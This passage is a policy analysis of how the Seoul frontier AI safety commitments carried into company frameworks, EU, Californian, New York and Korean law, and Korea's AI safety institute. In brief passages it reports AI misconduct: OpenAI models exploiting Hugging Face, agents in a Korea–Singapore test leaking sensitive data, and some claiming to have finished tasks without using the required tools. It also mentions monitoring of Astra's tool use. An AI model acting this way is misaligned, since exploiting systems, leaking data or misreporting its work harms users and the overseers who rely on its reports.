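The stronger safeguards of May 2025 are nonetheless a good example of a framework affecting a product. Anthropic's policy required protection against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It applied them as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed the policy's threshold for requiring them. Anthropic says the policy gave it an incentive to develop these protections, and the sequence of events supports this. But the policy predates the Seoul commitments, so the commitments deserve little of the credit.

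Anthropic has no comparable threshold for cyberattacks. Before it dropped the category in 2026, it said only that it would investigate advanced hacking skills and consider giving users different levels of access to models that had them. If Anthropic holds back a model because of its hacking skills, it is therefore making a judgement outside its framework's thresholds.

OpenAI does have a threshold for cyberattacks, and it affected a model called Astra in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. The next day it announced this in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed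 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The framework was only one cause. OpenAI also cited a separate incident in which its models had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI's account makes it possible to separate some of their effects.

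| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Required its strictest security for work with Astra, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools | The finding that Astra might have Critical capability |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run | Both, along with rapid progress in its research |
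| Required stronger safeguards for Astra's release | The Critical threshold |

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, and it reported that these measures delayed its research. A company would be unlikely to accept such burdens only to make its framework look effective, although the Hugging Face incident would have justified some of them even without a framework.

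Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is less clear. Under the 2025 framework, it should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, it stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls and let some training and testing of Astra continue. This was consistent with the rule if the new controls counted as adequate safeguards, but OpenAI had not described in advance a standard for safeguards on Critical models. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra appeared to reach it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

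On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Company officials told reporters that Astra needed additional safety measures before its launch, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release but would let only a limited group of testers use the model's full power. Meeting the threshold thus changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. Paragraph IV allows such a release if the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

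OpenAI found that Astra might have crossed a threshold, slowed its work and added protections, which is close to what the companies described in Seoul. OpenAI did not mention the Seoul commitments in either of its August statements. It traced its approach to the framework it had published in December 2023, which already had a critical level for cyberattacks. Astra met the stricter wording from 2025, which OpenAI had introduced in the same revision that allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor did.

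## Have the Seoul promises become law?

Some of the Seoul promises have become law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and New York will require nearly the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union gets a similar result through a voluntary code that rests on binding law. Only the EU code includes the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. The official explanations of these texts do not mention Seoul, and the drafters of the laws and the code probably borrowed more from the companies' existing frameworks than from the summit.

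### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, legislators worded these duties broadly and left the details to a code of practice. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies those details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

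The safety chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers" whose models carry systemic risk. In practice, that means models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, plus any smaller ones the Commission's AI Office designates.

A signatory has to divide each risk in its framework into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the current model's abilities. The company describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one. For example, a developer whose model can explain published laboratory methods might define the next tier as guiding a novice through them, expect to reach it within a year, and plan to limit access to vetted users then. The company also has to explain who is responsible for managing risk, how it updates the framework, and whether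 governments or other outsiders influence its decisions.

The AI Office receives the full framework within five business days of the company approving it. But signatories publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore follow the code but break its Seoul promise by publishing nothing. Mistral AI may be in this position.

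When the code came out, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

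The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. A model that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law applies. Only a "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

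The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and its internal governance. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from using its own models internally, a use the Seoul commitments did not clearly cover. It normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months.

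A developer must publish the framework itself. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing changes.

The most important provision makes a company's own framework enforceable. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a framework, fails to follow it or makes misleading statements about it. This gives companies' lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording, because continuing development is now a legal risk for a developer that wrote "we will pause" but almost no risk for one that wrote "we may consider pausing."

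### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law. The June 2025 version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Legislature, 2025) provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

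Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the text with one modelled on California's, removed the ban on deployment, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

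The final version covers the same large developers as SB 53 and lists the same ten subjects, but developers must describe their approach "in detail". They must publish the framework on their websites and send summaries of internal risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's law, New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

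The new office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration opposes separate state rules. In 2025, Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to sue states.

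Members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override state laws directly. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The Senate draft comes closer than SB 53 or the RAISE Act to the Seoul promise not to deploy dangerous models, except that the government could make the decision. Congress had not passed either proposal by early December 2026.

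### What the laws kept, dropped and added

The table compares the eight Seoul commitments with the EU code and the final versions of the two state laws. The numbers in the EU column refer to the code's measures and commitments.

| Seoul commitment | EU code | California and New York | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Continuous checks, and a full assessment before release (1.2) | Describe the approach, and publish a summary of results by the time of release | Carried over |
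| II. Set thresholds | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached (4.1) | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Carried over, but companies still choose them |
| III. Explain safeguards | Describe them for each tier (1.1) | Describe how the company applies them | Carried over |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (4.2) | Describe how the company reviews risks before deployment or extensive internal use | Kept in the EU, dropped in the states |
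| V. Invest in safety and contribute to standards | Keep the framework state of the art and provide resources (1.3, 8.2) | Review the framework yearly and describe how it uses standards | Weakened |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Detailed division of duties (8.1, 8.2) | Describe internal governance | Carried over, with more detail in the EU |
| VII. Be open with the public, and share more with trusted actors | Full framework for the AI Office, summary for the public if necessary (1.4, 10.2) | Framework online, and confidential summaries of internal risks for the state | Stronger for governments, weaker for the EU public |
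| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | Describe their influence on decisions, and usually use outside evaluators (1.1, 7.4) | Describe and disclose the use of outside assessors | Carried over, but narrower in the states |
| None | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days (9.3) | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added |
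| None | Protection for whistleblowers, backed by a separate EU directive (8.3) | Protection in California only | Added, except in New York |
| None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Added |

The rules differ most on the promise to stop. An EU signatory must not proceed with a new model if it finds that the risk is above its own threshold and that no safeguard will bring the risk down. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. In California or New York, a company may release such a model as long as its framework allows this and it discloses its assessment honestly. As under the Seoul commitments, the company decides what risk is acceptable, but an EU signatory must justify that decision to the AI Office, which has the power to question it.

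The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable argument for the American approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Hochul's objection to the original RAISE Act was also fair, since nobody had agreed how much risk was "unreasonable". But the legislature could have kept the ban and tied it to each company's own threshold, as in Seoul. That would have been more specific than the June 2025 version without requiring the state to choose a number.

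The laws are clearer than the Seoul commitments about which risks count. The two states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. CSIS notes that the EU also covers wider social risks, such as large-scale manipulation.

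Incident reporting is an addition to the Seoul promises, but the American definitions of an incident are narrow. If hackers steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone is not reportable in California or New York. The EU code requires the developer to report it within five days. The original RAISE Act would also have covered such a theft if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

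Whistleblower protection could help outsiders learn whether a company follows its framework. California bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. New York's legislators removed similar protections from an earlier draft, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

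Outside testing has been harder to turn into law. California's legislators added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill. The EU code requires independent evaluators but exempts models similar to ones already considered safe and companies that cannot find qualified experts. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires third-party evaluation and takes effect in 2027.

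A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.01% of that turnover, so the threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit may matter more there than the fine.

### Did the laws come from Seoul?

The recitals and findings of these three texts do not name the Seoul commitments. A mention there, or in a drafter's statement, would be the clearest evidence of a direct link.

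The EU code has ten recitals, which refer to the AI Act and to principles such as proportionality and precaution. The chapter mentions the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as a possible source of information about risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. This connects the code to the governments' plans in Seoul, but not to the companies' promises.

California's legislators credited a state working group of experts and its report on frontier AI. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rewrote it in July 2025 to include the report's findings. The legislators also found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. This finding is the best evidence of an indirect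 link to Seoul. The Seoul deadline had probably made such frameworks more common, although legislators could have seen them at the leading developers without it.

The New York State Legislature (2026) repeated California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word, so California was the immediate source for this passage.

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, came closest to saying that a law derived from the Seoul commitments. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, he said of companies' voluntary safety commitments that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". He could have meant the Seoul commitments, the White House commitments of 2023 or the companies' own policies. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores complained that companies had failed to keep voluntary commitments, again without naming Seoul. He took New York's cybersecurity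 rules as his model, arguing that minimum standards protect careful companies from rivals that cut corners.

Bores and his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, also used other laws to support their case, in statements titled *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* and *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* traced the proposal to SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it already included a written safety protocol. American legislators therefore had a source for the idea that predated the company commitments.

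CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the code and the California report. Markus Anderljung, who had written about risk thresholds for companies, was a vice-chair for the code's safety chapter. The states' limit of 10²⁶ operations does not appear in the Seoul commitments, and CSIS traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order.

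This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the later texts came directly from Seoul. The summit may still have had some influence, since CSIS includes the company commitments among the nine texts it compares, and people who worked on the later texts would have known about those commitments. But nobody has shown that a particular provision came from the summit.

### Who publishes because of the law?

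For a large American developer, publishing a framework is no longer good evidence that it takes its Seoul promise seriously. California law would require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish one even if they had never signed. What they write about stopping is better evidence, because California does not require them to promise to stop. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, publication would again depend mostly on the companies' own promises, apart from the summaries the EU code sometimes requires.

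The laws apply to companies based on the size of their models, their revenue and where they do business, whether or not they signed anything in Seoul. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, one from OpenAI and two from xAI. The count is probably too low, since developers often keep their training figures secret. It included no Anthropic models, although Anthropic publishes documents to comply with California's law.

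None of the eight signatories without a published framework was on that list either. IBM and Samsung Electronics easily exceed the revenue limit, but California and New York could require a framework from them only if they trained a large enough model. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai) may fall below both the revenue and model-size limits. A foreign headquarters would not exempt the Chinese companies if they operated a large enough model in New York.

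The EU's limit is ten times lower, and Epoch AI estimated that about fifteen more models fell between the two limits. Some of the eight companies may therefore have duties in Europe, as Mistral AI does under the code it signed. South Korea's AI Basic Act separately imposes duties on companies operating there. A signatory whose models are too small for any of these laws to cover can break its Seoul promise without being fined.

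## What did South Korea do at home after the summit?

South Korea founded the AI safety institute that Yoon had announced at the summit and passed a law with safety duties for the most powerful AI models. Both are modest in practice. The institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, and the government is not yet imposing fines under the law. Of the two Korean companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Naver published a framework in 2024 but dropped the most relevant parts in 2026, while Samsung Electronics wrote about AI in consumer devices. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, also wants Korea to play a leading role in AI, though mainly as a chip supplier and an early adopter.

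### The AI safety institute

The institute, directed by Kim Myung-joo, opened in November 2024, six months after the summit. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public research body under the Ministry of Science and ICT. When the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the ministry's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) presented the institute as part of the new system for governing AI. Article 12 of the Act is devoted to the institute, as shown in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation (2026).

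The evaluators run advanced models themselves. They check whether someone could use a model for cyberattacks, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether users can bypass its safeguards. The institute also represents South Korea when working with its foreign counterparts, including in the Network, which met in Seoul in July 2026.

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published the models' names and what the tests covered, but no results. The main model whose results had been published was Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. This secrecy led some people to question what the institute was achieving. Others in the industry suspected that it did not want to reveal how far Korean models, including some government-funded ones, lagged behind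 foreign ones.

The institute changed its policy in June 2026, when it published detailed results from a joint test with Singapore of how AI agents leak data. Agents sometimes looked up, sent or disclosed sensitive information by mistake while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their tasks well did not always handle data safely, and some claimed to have finished a task without using the tools it required. Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible about future tests unless the company refused, and that it might leave out a model's name on request. The report on the Singapore test already identifies the models only as A, B and C. The new policy is an improvement, but the companies with the worst results will have the strongest reasons to refuse publication.

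South Korea also signed agreements with three leading developers that spring. The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April and with Anthropic on 18 June, and the institute signed with OpenAI on 17 June. OpenAI and the institute plan to share methods for testing high-risk abilities and to use the institute's Korean-language data in joint tests. The work with Anthropic includes attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses. As 이 describes the agreements, none of the developers promised the institute access to models before release, which several companies give its British counterpart.

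### Six evaluators and five servers

In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament from the governing Democratic Party, released figures he had obtained from the science ministry and the institute. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), a report for the news site ZDNet Korea, added Britain's published staff numbers, and the table shows the comparison.

| | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
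| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | 8.9 billion won |
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | About 121.6 billion won |
| United States | 34, with plans for 80 | About 23.2 billion won |
| Japan | 31, with plans for 60 this year and about 200 eventually | More than 80 billion won |

Britain's budget is almost 14 times as large as South Korea's, and the American budget is 2.6 times as large. The staff numbers are harder to compare because the British figure covers the whole institute, while the Korean figure of six covers only the evaluation office and leaves out a seventh member who works on law and standards. A fairer count would narrow the gap, but six people could hardly test 42 models in as much depth as Britain's technical staff can.

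The Korean evaluators also had only five servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models, two of them rented from a private company. Lee's office said these were too few to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models with their safeguards removed. The British institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth £1.5 billion.

Lee proposed amending the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with control over its own budget and hiring. The science ministry finances the development of Korean models and also oversees the institute that tests them, so a separate budget would make it easier for the institute to publish a bad result. Independence would not in itself pay for more staff or servers. Kim accepted that Britain was ahead of everyone else in evaluation and said his institute was strengthening its own abilities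 to catch up.

The government spends very little of its AI money on safety. For 2027, the ministry proposed an AI budget of 9.42 trillion won, an increase of 84.3%, including 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GPUs (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, another Democratic Party member, Lee Ju-hee, criticised the 224-fold gap between the more than 6 trillion won spent on performance and infrastructure and the 27.4 billion won spent on safety (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

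The ratio is partly misleading, because chips and data centres cost far more than evaluators. But the government could double its safety spending for less than half a percent of what it planned to spend on performance and infrastructure. Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reported that the ministry had promised to announce safety measures in December. The AI budget was still 9.4 trillion won after the National Assembly met on 2 December, according to 김's *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (2026).

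### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and sets duties in three areas: telling users about generative AI, managing "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as health care, and ensuring the safety of "high-performance" AI. Article 32 covers the safety duties for high-performance AI, Articles 33 to 35 cover the duties for high-impact AI, and one system can be subject to both, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

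Article 32 of the AI Basic Act is the part closest to the Seoul commitments. It covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). California and New York use the same threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds that the system should use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broadly affecting people's fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to manage them. It must also deal with safety incidents and submit its results to the government, as described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

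A few models probably exceed the computing limit, including the three from OpenAI and xAI that CSIS counted. It is less clear whether any of them meets the other two criteria, so Article 32 may not apply to any system yet. No Korean model was on CSIS's list.

That could change if the government carries out its plan for a Korean frontier model. If each of the 10,000 new GPUs sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, a cautious guess for that generation of chips, together they would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A single long training run on publicly funded chips could therefore produce the first Korean model above the limit.

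The Act also applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. A company with no office in South Korea may have to appoint a local representative if its revenue was at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or it has a million daily users in the country. Several of the American companies that signed the Seoul commitments are large enough to meet at least one condition.

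### The delay in fines

The government has postponed most enforcement. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced that the ministry would impose no fines for at least a year. The ministry is also generally not opening investigations during this period, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Ordinary fines will therefore start no earlier than late January 2027, and officials have said they may extend the delay, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

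The fines will be small even then. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* explains that the maximum is 30 million won, about $20,300, and that a company pays only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. California's maximum is almost 50 times higher. The bad publicity from a government order would matter more than the fine to a company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

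The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* is harshly critical. It points out that ministry documents describe the delay as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", and that the government renamed its National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. The criticism is fair about enforcement but goes too far about the law, because in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A company that ignores Article 32 is therefore already breaking the law, although it will probably pay nothing for now.

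Later changes to the Act have mostly promoted the use of AI. Amendments in force since July 2026 encourage public bodies to buy AI products and define which groups have difficulty using AI, including job seekers and farmers, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### The Act compared with the Seoul commitments

| What companies promised in Seoul | What Article 32 requires |
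|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life (I) | The same |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | Nothing comparable, because the computing limit only determines which systems the article covers |
| Explain and apply safeguards (III) | Reduce the risks |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold (IV) | Nothing comparable |
| Publish a safety framework, and share further details with trusted actors (VII) | Submit results to the government, with no duty to publish them |
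| No promise on incidents | Monitor and respond to safety incidents |

Like California and New York, South Korea made the procedural promises binding but left out the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be reduced enough. Its law does less for the public than theirs, because a developer can comply without publishing a framework. South Korea's law could be more useful to the government, which receives the results of risk assessments, but officials would need enough experts to judge whether those results are reliable, and six evaluators could not check many.

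### Naver's first framework

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine and develops its own language models, announced its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, four weeks after the summit and almost eight months before the Paris deadline. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called the framework the first of its kind in the country.

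The company dealt with two kinds of risk in different ways. "Loss of control" meant AI systems severely disempowering humanity, and "misuse" meant people using them for purposes such as making biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver (2024) sorted systems into three classes by capability. Hyper-scale AI, its term for large but less advanced systems, had no fixed assessment schedule. Frontier AI, the most capable systems of the present and the next few years, was to be assessed every three months, or sooner if its performance had increased sixfold. The company wrote that computing power could indicate performance. It would set a schedule for future AI once that class's abilities became clearer.

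For example, if Naver assessed a frontier model in January and trained a successor with six times the computing power by February, it would assess the successor in February instead of waiting until April. But the framework did not specify what Naver would test for, which results would be unacceptable, or whether Naver's own models counted as frontier AI. If they lagged behind the world's best, they might have belonged to the class of models with no assessment schedule.

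To assess the risk of misuse, Naver asked whether a system was general-purpose or special-purpose and how much it needed additional safeguards. It then made one of four decisions based on the answers.

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy the system and monitor it | Withhold it until additional safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open it to authorised users only | Do not deploy it |

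A public chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would belong in the top right cell, and Naver would withhold it until that ability was restricted. The bottom right cell comes closest to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, though it covers deployment but not development. Naver did not define "low" and "high", so the decision depended on its staff's judgement. A working group chose which issues to take to the board's risk management committee, which made the final decisions.

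### Naver's second framework

On 7 July 2026, the company published a new version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), and began calling the first one a beta. The new version is about services such as search summaries and a shopping agent. It works in three steps:

1. Naver identifies risks using a grid of nine categories. It considers users, other members of society and businesses in its AI ecosystem, and asks how a service could endanger their lives or safety, cause them economic loss, or discriminate against them.
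2. It estimates the impact. A service in one of the fields that the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact gets an assessment before launch if the potential harm is great. Other services get safeguards suited to their purpose and to how widely people will use them.
3. It tests the service, decides whether it meets Naver's standards, and continues testing after launch with the help of users' complaints.

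In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center, which advises the teams that run each service and is partly independent of them. The board remains the final authority.

The new version is better suited to most of what Naver does. The company points out that its services now combine several models, including some from other developers, and that combining them can create risks that no single model has. A badly designed shopping agent is also more likely than a rogue superintelligence to harm Naver's users.

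However, the risks that the Seoul commitments addressed are almost absent from the 2026 version. It does not mention loss of control, biochemical weapons, the three classes of AI or the three-month schedule, and it has no rule against deploying a dangerous system. Biological misuse could still come under the protection of life and safety, but Naver describes no test or limit for it. If version 2.0 fully replaces the beta, Naver no longer has the kind of safety framework it promised, and METR's December 2025 count is out of date on this point.

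The companies had agreed in Seoul to explain changes in their approach. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver explained why it shifted its focus to services, both in the document and at a forum in Seoul the next day. Naver did not explain why this meant dropping the rules on extreme risks, which it could have kept alongside the new ones.

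### What Samsung published

Samsung Electronics published a five-page *AI Safety Framework* about on-device AI in consumer electronics. The company wants to protect users' privacy, make its systems reliable and defend them against malicious attacks. These aims are sensible for a maker of such devices, but they do not cover the severe risks that companies promised to address.

The mismatch may come from confusing two promises. Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics* page says that the company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it by announcing the framework, among other things, at the Paris summit in February 2025. That pledge asked for internal policies on managing risk, and Samsung's document could reasonably count as one. But the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung had also signed, required companies to publish a framework with thresholds by the Paris summit.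 Samsung met the deadline, but its document satisfied only the business pledge.

Samsung could argue that a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. It could have said so in a short framework and explained what it would do if it trained a larger model.

### Korean diplomacy after Yoon

Yoon, who had made AI governance a personal cause, declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Lee Jae Myung, from the rival Democratic Party, won the presidential election that June. Lee kept the aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. His government's plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has three main goals: to build an ecosystem for AI innovation, to spread AI throughout the country, and to contribute to a "global AI basic society", in which everyone benefits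 from the technology.

Lee set out his international policy on 24 July 2026 in a speech, the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the Seoul Declaration, it was not signed by other governments. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Broadcom sat on stage with Korean business leaders, according to The Korea Herald.

Lee made four promises. South Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain through its memory chips, and would adopt AI faster than any other country. It would help other countries, including developing ones, build AI suited to their own languages and industries, partly through a Global AI Hub with international organisations. It would also make AI more responsible and human-centred. Of these promises, Lee mentioned safety only in the last, when he offered to share Korea's experience of deploying safe and trustworthy AI under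 the AI Basic Act.

Two of the three goals that Yoon's government promoted in Seoul, innovation and inclusivity, therefore remain central to Korean policy, but safety has become less prominent. Lee did not mention the Seoul summit, the company commitments or the safety institute, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which had all signed those commitments, were on stage with him. He was addressing investors, so he had reason to emphasise chips and markets, but the 2027 budget has similar priorities.

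In September 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, suggested that South Korea could test AI systems for the United States and China if the two countries could not inspect each other's (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). The United States had proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI accidents, but neither would easily let its rival examine its most important models. Kim thought an international control system like the one for nuclear weapons might eventually emerge. In August he had told British officials, who coordinate the Network, that South Korea would actively join any shared evaluation scheme.

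Kim called the third-party role a hope and said South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and better evaluation skills. The idea was still at the concept stage in October, according to *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026).

Kim is right about evaluation skills, but the need for a Korean frontier model is more debatable. Companies that build such models do have more influence, and *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (김, 2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body to set safety standards. But the British government became the leading evaluator without building a frontier model of its own. It hired specialists, secured computing power and persuaded companies to provide models before release. More evaluators would therefore probably bring South Korea closer to this role than a national model would, and at much lower cost.

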